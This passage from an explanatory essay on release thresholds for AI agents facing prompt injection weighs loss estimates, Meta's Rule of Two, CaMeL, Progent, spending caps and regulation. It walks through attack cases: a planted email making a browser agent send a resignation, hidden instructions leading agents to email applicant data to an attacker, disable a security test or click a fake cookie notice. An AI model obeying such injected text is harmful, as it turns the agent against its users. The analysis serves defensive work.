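Field monitoring checks the estimates behind the rule. The developer tolerates 20 diverted payments a year, at $5,000 each. If investigators find a quarter of them, they will confirm two or more in about one month in 15 when losses are exactly at the limit, so a trigger of two a month causes few false alarms. A trigger of five would be too high, because it would go off about as rarely even if losses were five times the limit. These figures assume that attacks succeed independently. If two confirmed payments came from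 the same text, the developer should act at once, because the text may be working on other customers.

The developer must also be able to act on the trigger. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A stopped agent may already have passed a valid credential to another service, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work that is already under way. OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving agents broad autonomy.

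Approval needs an expiry date because attackers improve. Opus 4.5 with its November 2025 browser safeguards did much worse against the stronger attacks Anthropic used in 2026. The ninety-day limit is a judgement, and a shorter one would be sensible for a more attractive target. Changes to the product should also end the approval early. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that could only read data until an update let it also write.

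### Three agents, one result shared by two

The same method can produce very different limits for different agents. The table applies it to three invented agents, again with $100,000 in tolerated losses for each. The reader agent summarises emails and web pages. The coder works in an isolated environment with no passwords or internet access, and can only propose changes. The payer is the invoice agent, which is being considered for the $5,000 tier.

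| | Reader | Coder | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect before another decision | A false summary | A harmful proposed change | $5,000 sent to a thief |
| Average loss per success | $20 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Attackers per year | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Permitted rate | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Scenarios broken | 24 of 300 | 3 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| Upper bound | 11% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Yearly loss at the upper bound | $44,000 | $26,000 | $260,000 |
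| Decision | Release | Release | Restrict to $1,000 |

The coder and the payer have the same test result, but only the coder gets the powers its developer requested. The reader passes despite having by far the worst result.

These decisions depend on accurate loss estimates. The $20 estimate for the reader would be far too low if users paid invoices using account numbers from its summaries, so the developer might show account numbers and deadlines directly from the original message. The summary also shouldn't load images from addresses the agent writes, because loading one can send private text to an attacker's server.

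The coder's $500 covers the time to find and discard a bad change, which assumes that someone or something finds it. In OpenAI's version of this case, a repository contains text instructing a coding agent to install unapproved outside code and disable a security test. OpenAI recommends that the repository's rules block both and that the agent be unable to merge its changes, which would be a much stronger barrier than a tired human reviewer.

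With a $1,000 cap, the payer's yearly loss at the upper bound falls to $52,000. That leaves room for the number of attackers to grow to about 3,800, which is a thin margin. At one cent per attempt and ten attempts per target, an attacker who breaks 1% of targets spends about $10 per success to gain up to $1,000, so more attackers would probably come. The developer should release this tier only if it can detect the increase and quickly make the agent ask for approval of every new payee.

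### Where other forms of limit fail

A fixed rate is easy to check, and every customer can understand it. But it doesn't adjust when exposure grows or when a successful attack does more damage, and it depends heavily on the choice of test. A developer who applied the payer's 1% limit to the reader would withhold a useful product. The same developer could lose millions by applying the reader's 25% limit to the payer.

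A comparison with people adjusts more easily to tasks that nobody does perfectly, but the result depends on which people are chosen. Anthropic compared auto mode with an average user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) aims higher, for a browser agent that users could trust like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". OpenAI gives no figure for how often such a colleague would fall for an attack.

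An agent could also match a person's average error rate and still make mistakes that no person would. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email telling the browser agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead. A thousand copies of one agent might also obey the same strange email on the same morning, which a thousand colleagues are unlikely to do.

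A minimum cost per success would require attacks to cost more than they earn. OpenAI has a similar aim, to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation." For the payer with a $1,000 cap, an attacker who spends ten cents on each target could succeed against no more than one in 10,000. This rule catches cheap attacks on valuable targets, which a fixed rate can miss. It doesn't protect against saboteurs, and a reusable payload or a cheaper model for writing attacks can bring the cost below the minimum even if the agent hasn't changed.

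The remaining option is to assume that attacks will succeed and limit the agent so that it can't do serious harm when hijacked. The release decision then depends on those limits, and the attack success rate matters much less.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a simple test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

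- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates with the outside.

An attacker needs all three properties to steal private emails. A hostile email must reach the agent, and the agent must be able to read the inbox and send its contents out. A developer can block the attack by removing any one of them, which means letting the agent process only emails from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or letting it send only to trusted recipients. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

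The reader has only the first two properties, so it passes. The coder also passes, because it reads untrusted text and runs code but has no access to anything sensitive. The payer has all three properties, so under the Rule of Two it could not pay new payees by itself, even if no attack had ever succeeded in testing. This rule is stricter than the tiers above, but the developer would not have to estimate exposure, which is the least reliable number in the payer's calculation.

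An agent can change which two properties it has during a session. Meta describes an agent that first browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still influence the agent, but it can't send anything out.

The three properties are hard to separate in practice. An email from a trusted friend's address may contain a forwarded newsletter or come from a hijacked account. Meta also warns that users may confirm a harmful action without reading the request, and the rule doesn't cover less severe outcomes such as misinformation in the agent's answer. An email-reading agent could therefore satisfy the Rule of Two and still regularly mislead its users.

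### Separating instructions from data

In the same post, OpenAI writes that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". A browser agent decides what to do next by looking at a page, and an attacker may have written part of that page. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gains a guarantee by giving up some of this flexibility. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison for using two models, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. Given a request to pay a supplier's latest invoice, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

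1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and extracts the two values. The interpreter stores them without showing them to the privileged model.
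4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and checks a policy before each tool call.

Hostile text in the invoice can't add a second payment, because the program already exists. It could still make the quarantined model return the thief's account number, and the planned payment would then go to the thief. The policy in the last step has to stop this, for example by requiring the account number to match the company's own supplier records. A developer who adopts separation without such policies protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them.

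CaMeL's drawbacks on standard tests are moderate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. It completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as much text. No injection of the kinds its developers set out to stop succeeded. The developers also demonstrated two ways information could leak from CaMeL indirectly.

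The guarantee can disappear when agents call other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

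On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL was applied to each agent separately. A developer with a 1% limit would have approved the system with CaMeL, although an attacker who understood the gap could exploit it. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel, which reduced the rate to 0.0%. The fix also lowered the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

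Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally have to look at the screen to know what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for everything that might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

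Attackers could still influence which branch an agent took. Many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Policies help little here because the same click might close a notice or buy a car, depending on what is on the screen.

There are also tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. CaMeL handles such cases by asking the user, which brings back the problem of users approving requests out of fatigue.

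A release rule should state which harms the attack success rate covers, even when the rate is zero. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence that checks each action against a list of permitted effects, drawn up from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth. The developers exclude harm that the user's own request permits. For example, if a user tells an agent to answer an email based on the earlier messages, an attacker who wrote one of those messages can influence the answer.

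### Caps and confirmations

A spending cap works no matter how the attacker took control, as long as the payment system enforces it. OpenAI recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the effect. If the cap is only an instruction telling the model to spend no more than $1,000, an attacker could override it. The cap also has to cover total spending, because a hijacked agent could make fifty payments that each fall just under a per-payment limit.

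A cap for each customer doesn't limit the developer's total loss. If one attack text worked on the agents of 10,000 customers with $1,000 caps, the customers could together lose $10 million. A second cap could limit how much all the agents combined can send to new payees in an hour. This would give the developer time to react, though it would also delay some legitimate payments.

Caps also don't prevent harms that are unrelated to the amount. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that renews a software subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and price are within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

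The protection a confirmation provides depends on how often people reject unwanted actions. At the upper bound, the payer with a $5,000 cap would lose $260,000 a year. Confirmations would have to stop about 62% of the diverted payments to reduce that loss to $100,000. Participants in Yan's study stopped about 60% of unwanted actions, and Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6%. At the testers' rate, the payer would still lose about $225,000, so a developer can't count a confirmation as a safeguard without measuring how often it works.

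The approval request should also show the reviewer the proposed effect and its destination, as OpenAI advises. These details should come from the payment system, because a hijacked agent describing its own request could say a thief's account was a regular supplier's.

### What Progent prevented and what it cost

Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and how. A language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them as the agent works. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used eight user tasks in each of three applications and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval, to try to get the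 rule-writing model to allow it.

| | Banking | Slack | Office tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, no defence | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| With Progent, standard attack | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| With Progent, adaptive attack | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed, no defence | 31.9% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 45.2% |
| With Progent, standard attack | 31.9% | 20.8% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
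| With Progent, adaptive attack | 31.0% | 19.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent prevented about five in six successful attacks, but the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. If users repeat the tasks that fail, the agent reads hostile text again each time. Successful attacks per completed task fell by a factor of less than four.

The averages combine three quite different results. In banking, Progent stopped nine attacks in ten without reducing the amount of work completed. On Slack, it stopped most attacks but reduced completed work by more than half. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so Progent prevented nothing, and it halved the completed work. Based on these figures, a developer would use it for banking but not for the office tasks, at least until a stronger attack succeeded there.

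Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. The researchers think that making the request sound routine made the agent less likely to obey it, and they caution that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They tried only one design and did not test an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so it stands to gain if the principle works, though it reported the drawbacks plainly.

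*AgentDyn* (2026) found a similar trade-off on tasks that change as the agent works. Most defences on agents running GPT-4o had very low attack success rates, largely because they blocked too much, and the agents completed much less work. Meta SecAlign did best, but it completed only 53.4% of these tasks, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. Because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, a release rule should also set a minimum for completed work, measured in the same runs as the attacks.

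### Does any law or standard set a number?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, with protections appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare an attack success rate.

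According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article's obligations now begin on December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for the rest, so no developer had to comply with them in December 2026. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation took effect in July and extended the deadlines.

A European standard could fill in the details. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft cybersecurity standard that the European standards bodies sent out for comment in May. Like the payer's rule, it has clauses on acceptance criteria for tests, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the events that call for a new test. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that its measures don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the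 choice in its documentation.

In the United States, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that commenters widely saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents and wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

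Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* mentions a Princeton filing which argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. Reliability is a different quantity from attack success rate. If a regulator adopted these figures as attack success rate limits of 0.1% and 0.001%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to support the first limit and about 300,000 to support the second.

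An insurer that covered the payer would need to know more than the average yearly loss. Even if the policy looked profitable at $52,000 in expected losses, one text could empty every customer's $1,000 allowance on the same day. A limit on what all the agents can send in an hour would probably matter more to the insurer than cutting the attack success rate by another tenth of a percentage point.
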